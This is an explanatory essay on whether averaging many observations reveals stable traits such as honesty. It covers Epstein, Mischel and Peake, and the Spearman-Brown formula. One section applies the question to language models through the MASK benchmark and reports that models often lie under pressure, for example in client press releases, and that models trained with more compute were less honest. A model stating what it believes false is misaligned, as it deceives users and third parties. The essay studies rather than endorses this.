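# The aggregation principle: does averaging many observations reveal a stable honesty trait, in people and in language models?

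## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

According to the aggregation principle, one observation of a person's behaviour is a poor guide to what that person will do next time, but the average of many observations is a good guide to the average of many later ones. Psychologists call the summing or averaging *aggregation* and the resulting score a *composite*. In 1979 the American psychologist Seymour Epstein argued that the principle settled a long dispute over whether personality traits exist, but his critics thought it settled only part of it. The same question now arises for AI language models, because researchers judge a model's honesty by averaging its behaviour over hundreds of test items.

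Honesty illustrates the puzzle clearly. Suppose that half the children in a school cheat on one test and half cheat on the next, and that the two results correlate at .20. Then 60 per cent of the children who cheated the first time cheat the second time, against 40 per cent of those who did not. A teacher who used the first test to guess who would cheat on the second would be wrong four times in ten. Yet teachers, like everyone else, call some children honest and others dishonest, and decide whom to trust accordingly. These words may describe a real trait that one test is too crude to detect, or the trait may be much weaker than people suppose.

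### What a trait claim asserts

Calling a girl honest describes how she tends to behave, not just whether she told the truth today. Krahé (1990), in *Situation cognition and coherence in personality*, finds that most definitions of personality share two elements: a person's behaviour is regular over time and across situations, and this regularity distinguishes them from other people. A trait claim is therefore a claim about stable differences between people that show in many situations. People also use trait words to predict and explain behaviour. For example, they might say that Brian will forget the meeting because he is absent-minded, a case from the philosopher John Doris's *Character and Consistency*.

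The claim requires only relative consistency, which means that people keep their places in the ranking even though their behaviour changes with the setting. In an example from *The Person-Situation Debate*, a chapter of a W. W. Norton personality textbook, almost everybody talks more at a party than in a queue at a government office, but the most talkative person at the party will probably also be the most talkative in the queue. Few defenders of traits have wanted to claim absolute consistency, which would mean that behaviour does not change at all.

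Psychologists disagree about what a trait is. On one view described by Krahé, "honest" summarizes what a person has done. On another, it names a disposition, an inner tendency that produces honest acts when the circumstances call for them. For example, a child who has never had a chance to cheat has no record of cheating, but might still be disposed to cheat.

In everyday use of the word "honest", a few dishonest acts can also outweigh many honest ones, whereas an average counts each act equally. Krahé reports a 1986 study by Rothbart and Park which found that people want many instances to confirm a favourable trait word such as "honest" but few to overturn it. People may immediately stop calling someone honest for keeping a found wallet, but in a composite of fifty observations that act changes the score by two percentage points.

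### What a correlation across people measures

Most of the evidence in this dispute consists of correlations, so it helps to work one out by hand. The table shows invented data for five children who take two tests. Each test gives them ten chances to cheat, and a child's score on each test is the number of chances the child did not take.

| Child | Test 1 | Test 2 | Distance from Test 1 average | Distance from Test 2 average | Product |
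|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 9 | 6 | +2 | +1 | +2 |
| Ben | 8 | 4 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Carla | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| David | 6 | 7 | −1 | +2 | −2 |
| Ella | 5 | 3 | −2 | −2 | +4 |
| Average or sum | 7 | 5 | | | +3 |

The calculation compares each child with the group's average on each test. A child who stands on the same side of the average both times adds a positive product, and a child who switches sides adds a negative one. The products here sum to 3. To put the result on a scale from −1 to +1, one divides by the square root of the two sums of squared distances multiplied together. Both sums are 10, so the correlation is 3 divided by 10, or .30. Ella comes last on both tests, which pushes the figure up, and David, who climbs from fourth place to first, pulls it down. (With five real children a correlation of .30 could easily be luck. Real studies need far more.)

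The first step removes the group's averages, so the correlation doesn't measure how honest these children are overall. If every score on Test 2 were three points lower, the average would fall from 5 to 2, and the children would cheat at eight chances in ten on average. The correlation would still be .30, because each child would be the same distance from the new average as from the old one. If all five children had let every chance to cheat pass on both tests, their scores would not differ, and the correlation would be undefined because calculating it would require dividing by zero.

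### True score, error and reliability

David's jump may have been due to chance. For example, a neighbour's paper may have been in plain sight during the first test but not the second. Alternatively, the second test may have been of a kind on which David really is more honest than his classmates.

Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement error, grew out of work that Charles Spearman published in 1904. It treats each observed score as the sum of two parts:

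observed score = true score + error

The true score is the average a person would get over infinitely many independent repetitions of the same test. Error is the difference between a single score and that average, and it cancels out over many repetitions. "True" is a technical term here. If a test of cheating also rewards skill at arithmetic, that skill is part of the true score because it affects every repetition.

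The theory then asks how much of the spread in a group's scores reflects real differences. Statisticians measure spread by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and when errors are unrelated to true scores the two variances add up. Reliability is the share that belongs to the true scores:

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

If the true scores have a variance of 2 and the errors a variance of 8, reliability is 2 divided by 10, or .20. Two equivalent tests, with the same true scores and equally large errors, will then correlate at .20. One test barely predicts the next, even though every child in this example has a fixed level of honesty. A low correlation between single observations would be expected if honesty were stable and the tests were noisy, but also if the tests were precise and honesty were unstable, so the correlation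 alone cannot show which is the case.

Reliability depends on the group as well as on the test. The same test has a higher reliability, .50, in a school where the children differ more and the true-score variance is 8.

### Occasions and situations

Much of the dispute depends on what counts as a repetition. An occasion is one repetition of the same measurement in the same situation, such as another spelling test in the same classroom under the same teacher. A situation is a distinct kind of setting where one can observe behaviour, such as a school test, a playground game or a shop till.

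The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* describes a girl who tells her friends the truth but consistently lies to her parents and teachers, and remarks that few people would credit her with the virtue of honesty. Yet her behavior is stable with each audience. Someone who observed her in October and again in November would find her truthful with her friends and lying to her teachers in both months.

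Suppose half the children in a class are like her and the other half are the reverse, honest with adults and deceitful with friends. Two correlations describe this class, and they are at opposite ends of the scale.

- *Temporal stability* is the correlation, across persons, between the same behaviour in the same situation at different times. Truthfulness to teachers in October against truthfulness to teachers in November gives a figure near +1.
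- *Cross-situational consistency* is the correlation, across persons, between behaviour in different situations. Truthfulness to teachers against truthfulness to friends gives a figure near −1.

Averaging over many occasions with teachers removes the accidents of particular days and gives a clearer picture of how each child treats teachers. Averaging over teachers and friends together gives every child in the imaginary class the same middling score. It removes the difference between how each child treats teachers and friends, which is the most regular thing about these children. Real classes are much less extreme, but the example shows why psychologists have to say what they are averaging over before they claim that averaging removes error.

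The distinction also clarifies what sceptics about character deny. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character*, the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris accept "local" traits, which hold steady within a narrow kind of situation. They dispute global traits, such as an honesty that shows at the till, in the exam hall and at home. Evidence of temporal stability, however strong, therefore does not refute their position.

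Gordon Allport, an early defender of traits, objected in 1937 to the school honesty tests of the 1920s. He argued that researchers partly decide where one situation ends and another begins, and the children may divide situations differently. Krahé illustrates this point with a child who lies to escape punishment but does not steal from a classmate, because she has plenty of pocket money. A researcher who groups lying and stealing together as "dishonesty" will record her as inconsistent, although she lied to protect herself and had no motive to steal.

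### The challenge of 1968 and three replies

In 1968, Walter Mischel's book *Personality and Assessment* turned these difficulties into a crisis for the field. According to the W. W. Norton chapter's summary, he reviewed the research and argued that people's behaviour in one situation seldom correlates above .30, or at most .40, with their behaviour in another situation or with their personality scores. He concluded that, with the possible exception of intelligence, "the concept of personality traits as broad response dispositions is thus untenable".

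Some of the studies behind the challenge had found lower correlations than that. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) describes a 1929 study in which Theodore Newcomb followed 51 boys through 21 situations at a summer camp and kept daily records of behavior such as how much each boy talked at meals. The average correlation across situations was about .14. The result shocked Newcomb, who eventually gave up the subject and became a social psychologist.

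Whether a correlation of .30 or .40 is small depends on the comparison. David Funder and Daniel Ozer recalculated the results of some famous experiments on the power of the situation, including Stanley Milgram's on obedience, and found effects equivalent to correlations of about .40 or less. So the figures do not show that behaviour depends on the situation rather than the person. They also do not settle whether a person's honest acts are consistent enough to count as a single trait, a question on which there are three main views.

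Epstein argued that single acts are unreliable measurements of a trait, but that averaging enough of them reveals stable differences between people. Mischel replied that averaging hides the inconsistency in dispute. He grants that averages show some people to be more sociable or more punctual than others overall, and that this is useful for many purposes. But he objects that averaging over situations treats the pattern psychologists ought to explain as noise. A later view, associated with William Fleeson, is that the average and the variation are equally real, with a person's behaviour varying widely from moment to moment around a stable average.

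### Honesty in a language model

A language model can be wrong without lying, and a test that confuses error with lying measures knowledge instead of honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates them by comparing what the model states under pressure, what it believes, and what is true. The model lies when its statement contradicts its belief and is intended to make someone accept it as true. It is inaccurate when its belief contradicts the facts.

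One of their propositions is that the poverty rate in the United States in 2020 was 11.4 per cent. A model that gives this figure when asked neutrally, but writes in a client's press release that the rate was below 5 per cent, would be accurate but dishonest. A model that gives 8 per cent both when asked neutrally and in the press release would be honest but wrong.

Whether a language model believes anything in the human sense is debated, so Ren and colleagues use a working substitute. They put the factual question to the model three times without any pressure, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. They count consistent answers as a belief and record no belief if the answers conflict. They build the intent to mislead into the scenarios instead of checking for it in each case. The scenarios ask for texts, such as press statements and grant proposals, that could deceive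 a real audience. A second language model reads the answers and extracts what each one claims, which introduces ordinary measurement error. On 150 examples that the researchers also labelled by hand, the automatic verdicts matched their labels 86.4 per cent of the time.

Measuring honesty separately from accuracy made a large difference in practice. Among 27 models available by early 2025, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation .87) but less honest (−.60). These models are long out of date, and the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that an accuracy score cannot replace an honesty score.

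For a language model, honesty here means not asserting what the model believes to be false, and its *honesty rate* is the share of test items on which it meets that standard. The definition is lenient because silence, evasion, refusal and misleading by omission all count as honest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest lie rate of the ten models that Ren and colleagues list. It lied on 26.6 per cent of items, so its honesty rate was 73.4 per cent. But no model they show was openly truthful on more than 46 per cent of items, so more than a quarter of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's items must have ended in evasion, refusal or no settled belief.

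The psychologists' terms apply to language models with small changes. Models take the place of people, so correlations are calculated across models. As with the schoolchildren, a correlation does not show how honest the models are as a group. A test item is called a *scenario* and corresponds to a situation. An occasion is one run of a prompt, so a thousand runs of the same prompt are a thousand occasions in a single scenario. The runs can turn out differently because models usually pick their words partly at random.

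## The case for averaging: Epstein and the Spearman-Brown formula

Scientists disputed the value of averaging long before psychologists tested honesty. In March 1755 the English mathematician Thomas Simpson wrote to the president of the Royal Society that some prominent people trusted one careful observation as much as the mean of a great many. Traub recounts in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective* how Simpson examined this opinion mathematically by assigning a probability to each possible size of error.

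Psychologists met the problem when they began to test mental ability. Charles Spearman noticed that a person's results varied haphazardly from one trial to the next. In *Correlation Calculated from Faulty Data*, Spearman (1910) advised researchers to measure each person several times so that they could estimate the size of the errors from the differences between that person's results. Brown (1910) published an article next to Spearman's in *The British Journal of Psychology*. The two men had worked out, apparently independently, what is now called the Spearman-Brown formula, which describes how the reliability of a composite depends on the number of measurements in it.

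### Deriving the formula

In the earlier example, each school test has a true-score variance of 2 and an error variance of 8, so its reliability is .20. Suppose a teacher gives five such tests and adds up each child's scores.

A child whose true score is one point above the class average has that advantage on every test, and ends up five points ahead on the total. All the distances between children's true scores become five times as large. Variance is an average of squared distances, so the true-score variance becomes 25 times as large, from 2 to 50.

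Errors grow more slowly because they partly cancel. A child who gains three points by luck on Monday may lose two on Tuesday. With two tests, the square of a child's total error is

(e₁ + e₂)² = e₁² + e₂² + 2e₁e₂

If the errors on the two tests are unrelated, the last term is positive for some children and negative for others, and it averages to zero. Only the two squares remain, so the error variances add up. The total of five tests therefore has an error variance of 5 × 8 = 40 and a reliability of 50 ÷ (50 + 40), or .56.

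The general formula takes the same steps. Give each of *k* equally good items a total variance of 1. Two such items correlate at their reliability, *r*, so each item has a true-score variance of *r* and an error variance of 1 − *r*. For the sum of *k* items:

true-score variance = k² × r

error variance = k × (1 − r)

reliability = k²r ÷ (k²r + k(1 − r))

Dividing the top and the bottom by *k* gives the usual form:

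reliability = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

The table applies it to the school tests, where *r* is .20.

| Number of tests | True-score variance of the total | Error variance of the total | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | .20 |
| 5 | 50 | 40 | .56 |
| 10 | 200 | 80 | .71 |
| 16 | 512 | 128 | .80 |
| 36 | 2,592 | 288 | .90 |

The teacher can either add the scores or average them, since dividing every total by the same number doesn't change the ranking or the correlations. In an average of 16 tests, the true-score variance is still 2, but the error variance has fallen from 8 to 0.5.

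A reliability of .80 means that the total on 16 tests would correlate at .80 with the total on 16 more tests of the same kind. If scores follow a bell curve, a teacher who used the first total to guess whether a child would be in the top or bottom half of the class on the second would be right about 80 per cent of the time. If she used a single test to guess the child's half on the next test, she would be right about 56 per cent of the time.

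### How many items it takes

Researchers usually want to know how many items they need for a reliability they have chosen in advance. Calling this target *R* and solving the formula for *k* gives

k = R(1 − r) ÷ (r(1 − R))

For *r* = .20 and *R* = .80, this is .64 ÷ .04, or 16 items. For *r* = .05 and the same *R*, it is .76 ÷ .01, or 76 items. The next table gives other cases, rounded up to whole items.

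| Average correlation between items | Items for reliability .50 | Items for reliability .80 | Items for reliability .90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .05 | 19 | 76 | 171 |
| .10 | 9 | 36 | 81 |
| .20 | 4 | 16 | 36 |
| .30 | 3 | 10 | 21 |

Very weak items can therefore make a reliable composite if there are enough of them. At Newcomb's summer camp, the average correlation between boys' behavior in one situation and their behavior in another was only about .14. By the formula, 25 such situations would give a composite with a reliability of .80.

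The returns from adding items diminish quickly. For any positive *r*, moving from a reliability of .80 to .90 takes two and a quarter times as many items, and moving from .90 to .95 roughly doubles the number again. If the average correlation is zero, the composite has zero reliability however many items it contains, because there are no shared differences to accumulate.

### What the formula assumes

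The derivation assumes that the items are parallel, meaning they measure the same true score with equally large errors. It also assumes that the error on each item is unrelated to the errors on the others.

In 1923 the American psychologist Truman Kelley set out what makes two tests comparable. Traub reports that Kelley wanted people to practise beforehand, so that they would not do better on the second test just because they were used to the format. He wanted the items to match in difficulty and type, pair by pair, but not to be so alike that people would remember their earlier answers. A school that set the same trap for cheats twice would break this last condition, because a child who noticed the trap the first time would behave differently the second time.

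Real items are never exactly parallel. If they differ only moderately, the formula is still a fair approximation when *r* is the average correlation between items. It overestimates the benefit of adding poor items to a good test.

Related errors are more dangerous because they can make a composite look far more reliable than it is. Brown doubted that errors of measurement were random, and he later published results that he thought confirmed his doubts. Spearman replied that errors might be linked, for instance if a person were ill for both tests, but that the investigator should then design a better experiment.

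Suppose that two cheating tests taken on the same afternoon correlate at .20, and that half of this correlation comes from lasting differences in honesty and half from the children's moods that afternoon. If the school gives 16 tests in one afternoon, the Spearman-Brown formula yields a reliability of .80, and a second set of 16 on the same afternoon would correlate with the first at .80. But a set of 16 on another afternoon would correlate with the first at only .40, and no number of extra tests could raise that figure above .50. A child's mood that afternoon affects all the tests in a set, so averaging them doesn't remove its effect.

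Spearman's remedy works if the school gives one test on each of 16 afternoons, because the moods differ from test to test and largely cancel. The correlation between single tests falls to .10, but the composite becomes a better measure of lasting differences, with a reliability of .64.

### Epstein's daily records

By the 1970s psychologists routinely added up questionnaire items, but they often compared the totals with behaviour they had observed only once or twice. In 1979 Seymour Epstein argued that observations of behaviour needed to be combined too, and he ran four studies to show the effect.

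Epstein treated each piece of behaviour as one item in a "behaviour test", according to Krahé's *Personality and Social Psychology* (1992). He averaged each person's records for the odd-numbered days, did the same for the even-numbered days, and correlated the two averages across people. Psychologists call this correlation a split-half reliability. With two days of records it compares one day with another, and with 28 days it compares two averages of 14 days each.

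In the first study, people recorded their own emotions for a month. For a group of six pleasant emotions, such as feeling happy or calm, the average correlation was .36 between the first day and the second, but .88 between the odd and even days of the whole month. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts almost the same result, a reliability of .89 for 14 days with an average correlation of .36.

Epstein's second and third studies are less open to the objection that people might describe themselves the same way every day out of habit. In the second, an acquaintance recorded each person's impulsive and sociable behaviour for 14 days. The third used 12 days of objective measures, such as heart rate and whether a student borrowed a pencil from the tutor. In both studies, stability rose as more days were averaged.

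The first study also showed that correlations between two single days can be misleading. Self-punishment on day 1 correlated with self-punishment on day 2 at −.04, while for ways of discharging tension the correlation was .81. From those two days alone, a psychologist would have concluded that people differ reliably in how they discharge tension but not in how they punish themselves. Over the month this contrast disappeared, and most correlations were between .70 and .90. By the Spearman-Brown formula, composites of 14 days can reach that range only if the average correlation between single days is between about .14 and .39, so both of the two-day figures were largely due to chance.

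Averaging did not make everyone look stable. Epstein also calculated reliability separately for each person, and for the pleasant emotions it ranged from .13 for the least stable person to .95 for the most stable. Krahé infers that some people may not have a stable profile over time, or may change in a systematic way that an average cannot show. Epstein allowed for such people in the subtitle of his 1979 paper, *On Predicting Most of the People Much of the Time*.

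Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, later found the same pattern with a more careful sampling method. For six weeks, 42 students at the University of Illinois wore watches with alarms that went off at two random times a day. At each alarm they rated their current feelings and noted what they were doing, which produced 3,512 reports. Single responses were seldom very consistent, but averages were, with a stability over three weeks of .79 for positive feelings and .81 for negative ones.

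Diener and Larsen checked whether these figures merely reflected how people use rating scales, since someone who tends to choose high numbers will do so every week. They measured this habit and the wish to make a good impression, and controlled for both statistically. The stabilities fell only slightly, to .76 and .77.

Diener and Larsen also support Epstein by comparing averages across situations as well as across weeks. People's average levels tended to be consistent between work and recreation, between being alone and talking with others, and between novel and familiar settings. But the measures were mainly reports of feelings, which Diener and Larsen thought might be more consistent than outward behaviour, because situations differ in the behaviour they reward and punish. Such rewards and punishments seem especially likely to affect honest and dishonest acts, so we cannot assume that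 honesty is as consistent as happiness.

### Why single acts predict so little

Epstein thought a single act was a poor measure of a trait because it contains a lot of error and because it generalizes poorly to other situations. For example, whether a boy returns extra change at a shop depends partly on chance, such as whether he counted it, and partly on things peculiar to that shop, such as whether he likes the owner. Watching him at the same till a hundred times would average out the chance element, but it would still measure only how he treats that shopkeeper.

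An observer has to sample different acts to deal with the narrowness. Robert Gifford's 1982 study, described by Krahé, supports this. Scores on a questionnaire about how much people seek out company correlated more highly with a composite of several different sociable acts than with repeated observations of a single act.

Epstein's diagnosis can also explain Mischel's ceiling of .30 to .40. Suppose that single acts have a reliability of .20 and a questionnaire measures exactly the same trait with a reliability of .80. In classical test theory, the highest possible correlation between two measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which here is the square root of .16, or .40. Even with a perfectly reliable questionnaire, the correlation could not exceed .45. A real trait would therefore produce correlations of the size that Mischel took as evidence against traits if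 researchers compared a good questionnaire with one act at a time.

The same figures could also come from a weak trait measured precisely, so the explanation needs a test. If single acts are merely unreliable, their correlations with questionnaires should rise when researchers average the acts. The correlations did rise in Epstein's fourth study, where he collected self-reports and objective measures of behaviour over 14 days and compared the averages with participants' scores on standard personality inventories. According to the textbook chapter *Consistency Within and Across Situations*, his studies showed that aggregation could raise the correlations between behaviour, self-reports and other people's ratings above the usual limit of .30.

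Thomas Monson and colleagues proposed a different explanation of such results in 1982. The more acts a composite contains, the more likely it is to include at least one that the questionnaire predicts well. They showed that once a set contains such an act, adding others does not raise the correlation. They argued that psychologists would learn more by finding out which situations allow a trait to show itself than by averaging over all of them. This is a serious alternative to Epstein's account wherever a few acts produce most of the correlation. It does not explain the rise in stability in his first study, where he compared measures of the same kind and the increase followed the formula closely.

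Averaging does not always reveal a broad trait. Debbie Moskowitz observed children for eight weeks in 1982 and counted five kinds of dominant behaviour, such as giving commands, and five kinds of dependent behaviour, such as seeking help. Each kind became much more stable over time when she combined the counts across weeks. The sum of any four dominant behaviours also predicted the fifth better than single behaviours did. This was not true of the dependent behaviours, which correlated weakly with one another even after aggregation. A child who often sought help kept doing so, but this revealed little about the other four behaviours. The failure is evidence for the method, because it shows that averaging does not produce a broad trait from just any set of acts that a researcher groups together.

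### The comparison with intelligence tests

J. Philippe Rushton and his colleagues extended Epstein's point to psychological research in general. In 1981 Rushton, Douglas Jackson and Sampo Paunonen used classical test theory to explain that aggregation works because consistent tendencies accumulate over many measurements and random errors do not. Two years later Rushton, Charles Brainerd and Michael Pressley applied the argument to disappointing findings about children's development, including the weak link between moral judgement and altruistic behaviour. They interpreted the school honesty tests of the 1920s the same way.

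Their most persuasive example came from intelligence testing. Single items of the Stanford-Binet, a standard intelligence test, correlate with one another at only about .15, but the composite of performance items correlates with the composite of verbal items at about .80. The formula explains the difference, since two composites of 23 parallel items each would correlate at .80 if the single items correlated at .15.

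Mischel, who was sceptical about traits, treated intelligence as a possible exception to his conclusions, but single intelligence items correlate with each other no more strongly than many of the single acts he found inconsistent. Anyone who accepts that people differ in general intelligence therefore cannot dismiss a general honesty trait just because single honest acts correlate at .15 or .20.

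The argument does less to establish that honesty resembles intelligence. Makers of intelligence tests choose their items carefully, partly because of a result Marion Richardson published in 1936. As Traub explains, Richardson showed that discarding items that correlate weakly with the total makes a test of a given length more reliable. The remaining items are bound to correlate with one another. The occasions for honesty in everyday life are not selected this way, and a researcher who dropped every honesty test that correlated weakly with the others would get a more reliable score for a narrower quality.

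### What to average over, and when not to

In his second paper on the subject, published in 1980, Epstein distinguished several things researchers can average over. Averaging over each one removes a different kind of error, and the conclusions researchers can draw depend on which they choose.

Averaging over *occasions* reduces the influence of accidents such as a noisy room or an experimenter in a bad mood. Averaging over *situations* reduces the influence of whatever is peculiar to one setting, such as an exam hall or a shop. Epstein treated *stimuli*, the particular materials or tasks used in a study, in much the same way. If an experimenter makes people feel like failures by giving them impossible anagrams, the result may have more to do with anagrams than with failure, and the experimenter would need to try other tasks to find out.

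Averaging over *judges* reduces the effect of one observer's severity or inattention. The formula applies here too, with *r* as the correlation between two judges. Spearman found a correlation of .58 between pairs of observers in one case and only .22 in another, which his critic Karl Pearson blamed on incompetent observers. Reaching a reliability of .80 takes an average of three judges when the correlation is .58 and 15 when it is .22.

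Researchers can also average over *subjects*, the people they study. This helps to establish what people in general do, but it removes the differences between individuals. Krahé points out that averaging this way makes it harder to tell how consistent a particular person is.

Most of Epstein's own evidence in 1979 concerned averaging over time. His participants recorded their ordinary days, which covered many situations, but the odd and even days probably contained much the same mix. A student who spent every weekday in the library and every evening with the same friends would have had similar averages on odd and even days even if her behaviour depended entirely on where she was. The rise from .36 to .88 is therefore strong evidence that people's average feelings are stable over a month, but weaker evidence that the same people would keep their places in the ranking if their surroundings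 changed.

Epstein wrote in 1980 that behaviour is often so specific to the situation that findings from single situations tend not to replicate. But he also warned that inappropriate aggregation can lose information and lower both reliability and validity, the degree to which a score measures what it is supposed to measure.

The formula's arithmetic shows how this can happen. Five cheating tests with an average correlation of .20 give a composite with a reliability of .56. Suppose a researcher adds five more tests with the same variance that measure only chance. The true-score variance stays the same, the error variance more than doubles, and reliability falls to .36, even though the composite has twice as many tests.

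Averaging can also lose information when every item is precise. In the imaginary class, averaging over friends and adults gave every child the same middling score. Walter Mischel and Philip Peake argued in 1982 that real behaviour resembles this example closely enough to make averaging over situations the wrong response to the problem.

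## The case against: averaging over situations removes what is in dispute

In *Beyond Déjà Vu in the Search for Cross-Situational Consistency* (1982), Mischel and Peake accepted most of Epstein's results but denied that they bore on the dispute. Epstein's high figures measured stability over time, which nobody had questioned, whereas Mischel's doubts in 1968 were about consistency across situations.

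A test of consistency has to compare different behaviours. Mischel and Peake pointed out that of 105 correlations between the events Epstein had recorded objectively, only 7 were statistically significant, meaning too large to attribute easily to chance. At the usual threshold of one in twenty, chance alone would produce about five. Several of the seven were also close to automatic, such as the correlation between phone calls made and received, since people who call their friends tend to be called back.

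This count is weaker evidence than it looks because, in a group of 60 people, a correlation has to reach about .25 to be significant, so most real correlations of .10 or .15 would be missed. The result rules out strong consistency across most of these events, but to tell weak consistency from none, Mischel and Peake needed to estimate how large the consistency was.

### The Carleton College study

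Defenders of traits could reply that consistency had perhaps looked low in earlier studies only because researchers had not averaged enough. In 1936 G. J. Dudycha found that people who were punctual in one setting were only slightly more likely to be punctual in another, but as Diener and Larsen observe, Dudycha correlated single acts. Observers' ratings gave higher figures. In a 1978 study of delinquents, for example, ratings of angry and defiant behaviour correlated at .52 across situations. Diener and Larsen suggest that raters do some averaging themselves, because they judge a person from memories of many occasions.

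Mischel and Peake tested this possibility with 63 students at Carleton College. They took 19 measures of conscientiousness, including class attendance, handing in assignments on time and keeping a tidy room. Students at the college had suggested which behaviours counted as conscientious. The researchers observed each behaviour 2 to 12 times, which let them compare single observations with averages.

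| Average correlation | Single observations | Averages over occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal stability: the same measure at different times | .29 | .65 |
| Cross-situational consistency: one measure with another | .08 | .13 |

Averaging improved temporal stability, as Epstein said it would, more than doubling it, but it hardly changed consistency across situations. If scores follow a bell curve, students in the tidier half of the group over several room inspections would be in the tidier half again over the next several about 73 per cent of the time. The same students would be in the better half for attendance about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

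### Why more occasions did not help

A correlation is the covariance of two scores, which measures how they vary together, divided by a measure of each score's total spread. Accidents, such as a student oversleeping on Tuesday and missing a class, increase the spread of attendance scores. They don't change the average covariance between attendance and tidiness, because they are as likely to happen to tidy students as to untidy ones. Averaging over many Tuesdays reduces the spread and leaves the covariance alone, so the correlation rises until the accidental part of the spread is gone.

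The *correction for attenuation*, which Spearman introduced, estimates the value at which it would stop:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

For the Carleton averages, the temporal stability of .65 serves as the reliability of each measure, so correcting for unreliability means dividing the average correlation of .13 by .65 (the square root of .65 × .65). With unlimited observations of every behaviour, the average correlation between two of them would therefore be about .20.

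The table shows how slowly the correlation would approach this ceiling, given a stability of .29 for single observations and an error-free correlation of .20.

| Occasions averaged for each measure | Temporal stability | Cross-situational consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .29 | .06 |
| 5 | .67 | .13 |
| 10 | .80 | .16 |
| 50 | .95 | .19 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | .20 |

The observed correlation for single observations was .08 rather than .06, and correcting it gives .08 ÷ .29, or .28. The two estimates need not agree exactly, because both use rounded averages over many pairs of measures, and some measures had far more observations than others. An error-free correlation between .2 and .3 fits the results. This is well above zero but far below what people seem to have in mind when they call someone conscientious without saying about what.

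Diener and Larsen warn against accepting corrected correlations uncritically when consistency is itself the subject. The correction treats all change between occasions as error. Some of it is, as when an observer miscounts. But a student who keeps a tidy room in October and a messy one before the December exams has really changed, and a better instrument would still record the difference. Diener and Larsen think it is impossible to separate faulty measurement completely from unstable behaviour, so they report both corrected and uncorrected correlations.

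### Adding up the nineteen measures

Epstein's method allows another step. Instead of averaging only over occasions, a researcher can treat the 19 measures as 19 items in a test of conscientiousness and add them up. The Spearman-Brown formula then turns the average correlation of .13 into a respectable reliability:

(19 × .13) ÷ (1 + 18 × .13) = 2.47 ÷ 3.34 = .74

Mischel and Peake reject averaging over situations, though they don't dispute the arithmetic. They argue that averaging counts the differences between situations as error and so bypasses the question of whether behaviour is consistent across them.

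If each averaged measure has a total variance of 1, then on the Carleton figures .65 of it is lasting, because that is the measure's temporal stability. Only .13 is common to the different measures. The other .52 of the lasting variance comes from students who are reliably more or less conscientious in one particular respect, such as always attending class while living in a mess. The remaining .35 of the total varies from occasion to occasion. Summing 19 measures multiplies the common variance by 19 squared, but the other parts only by 19.

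| Part of the score | Variance in one measure | Variance in the sum of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Common to all the measures | .13 | 46.9 |
| Lasting, but peculiar to one measure | .52 | 9.9 |
| Changing from occasion to occasion | .35 | 6.7 |
| Total | 1.00 | 63.5 |

The reliability of .74 is 46.9 divided by 63.5. In a single measure, the lasting differences specific to one behaviour are four times as large as the differences common to all of them. In the sum, they make up less than a sixth of the variance, and the formula treats them as error, like oversleeping or miscounting, even though they are regular. A student who attends every class but never tidies her room is as predictable as one who does both, if we know which behaviour to predict.

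Mischel thought psychology should explain these regular differences. According to Diener and Larsen, he argued in 1979 that behaviour is stable within a setting because the rewards and penalties there stay the same, and that it varies between settings because people notice fine differences in what each one rewards. A student may lose marks for a late essay but face no penalty for an untidy room. An average of her punctuality and tidiness cannot show how she responds to that difference.

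The split also shows that one composite can have two reliabilities, depending on whether the second set of observations covers the same behaviours. If Mischel and Peake had observed the same 19 behaviours again, the lasting differences between people that are specific to each behaviour would have recurred, and the two totals should have correlated at about .90. For 19 different behaviours of the same general kind, the expected correlation is .74. Epstein's comparison of odd and even days is closer to the first case.

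Even the composite predicts any one new behaviour only weakly. On these figures, a total over the 19 measures would correlate at about .31 with a twentieth measure averaged over several occasions, which is close to what Mischel described in 1968 as the usual limit for predicting behaviour. Data from the same students can therefore yield a reliable composite and still show a low limit on predicting behaviour in a particular situation.

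### Epstein, Conley, and Jackson and Paunonen reply

The paper quickly drew replies. Krahé lists those by Daryl Bem, James Conley, David Funder and Epstein, and a joint one by Douglas Jackson and Sampo Paunonen. She explains that the exchange was heated because personality psychology would have nothing to study if behaviour had no consistency. She quotes Loevinger and Knoll, who wrote in 1983 that the field "should disappear" in that case.

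Epstein replied to his critics in *The stability of confusion* (1983). He had already argued in 1980 that a single kind of act is too narrow to measure a broad disposition. On this view, a low correlation between two Carleton measures is no more surprising than a low correlation between two questions in an intelligence test.

Epstein's comparison of single behaviours to items in an intelligence test is fair if the claim concerns a person's overall level. It helps less with Mischel and Peake's question, because people care about single situations but not about single test items for their own sake. For example, a lecturer wants to know whether a student will hand in her essay, and an employer wants to know whether a cashier will steal from the till.

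Conley's 1984 comment discussed how temporal stability relates to cross-situational consistency. A consistency coefficient means little until one knows how stable the measures are. A correlation of .13 would need no correction if both behaviours were perfectly stable, but it could understate a strong link if both were very unstable. The Carleton data fall between these extremes, with a corrected correlation of .20.

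Peake and Mischel answered Conley in *Getting lost in the search for large coefficients* (1984). The same Carleton records yield coefficients of .08 for single observations, .13 for averages over occasions, .20 after correction and .74 for the sum of all 19 measures, so people can defend traits by quoting the last figure or attack them by quoting the first. The coefficients correspond to different questions, and their size doesn't show which question is the right one to ask.

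Jackson and Paunonen raised a different issue in 1985, construct validity, which is whether a set of measures captures the quality it is named after. Low correlations between 19 behaviours count against a trait of conscientiousness only if all 19 are good signs of it. An average correlation can also hide groups of related behaviours. Suppose the measures fell into three groups of seven, six and six, with correlations of .44 inside each group and zero between groups. The average over all 171 pairs would still be .13. Conscientiousness would then be a loose name for three fairly consistent traits, and neither "no consistency" nor "one weak trait" would describe the students well.

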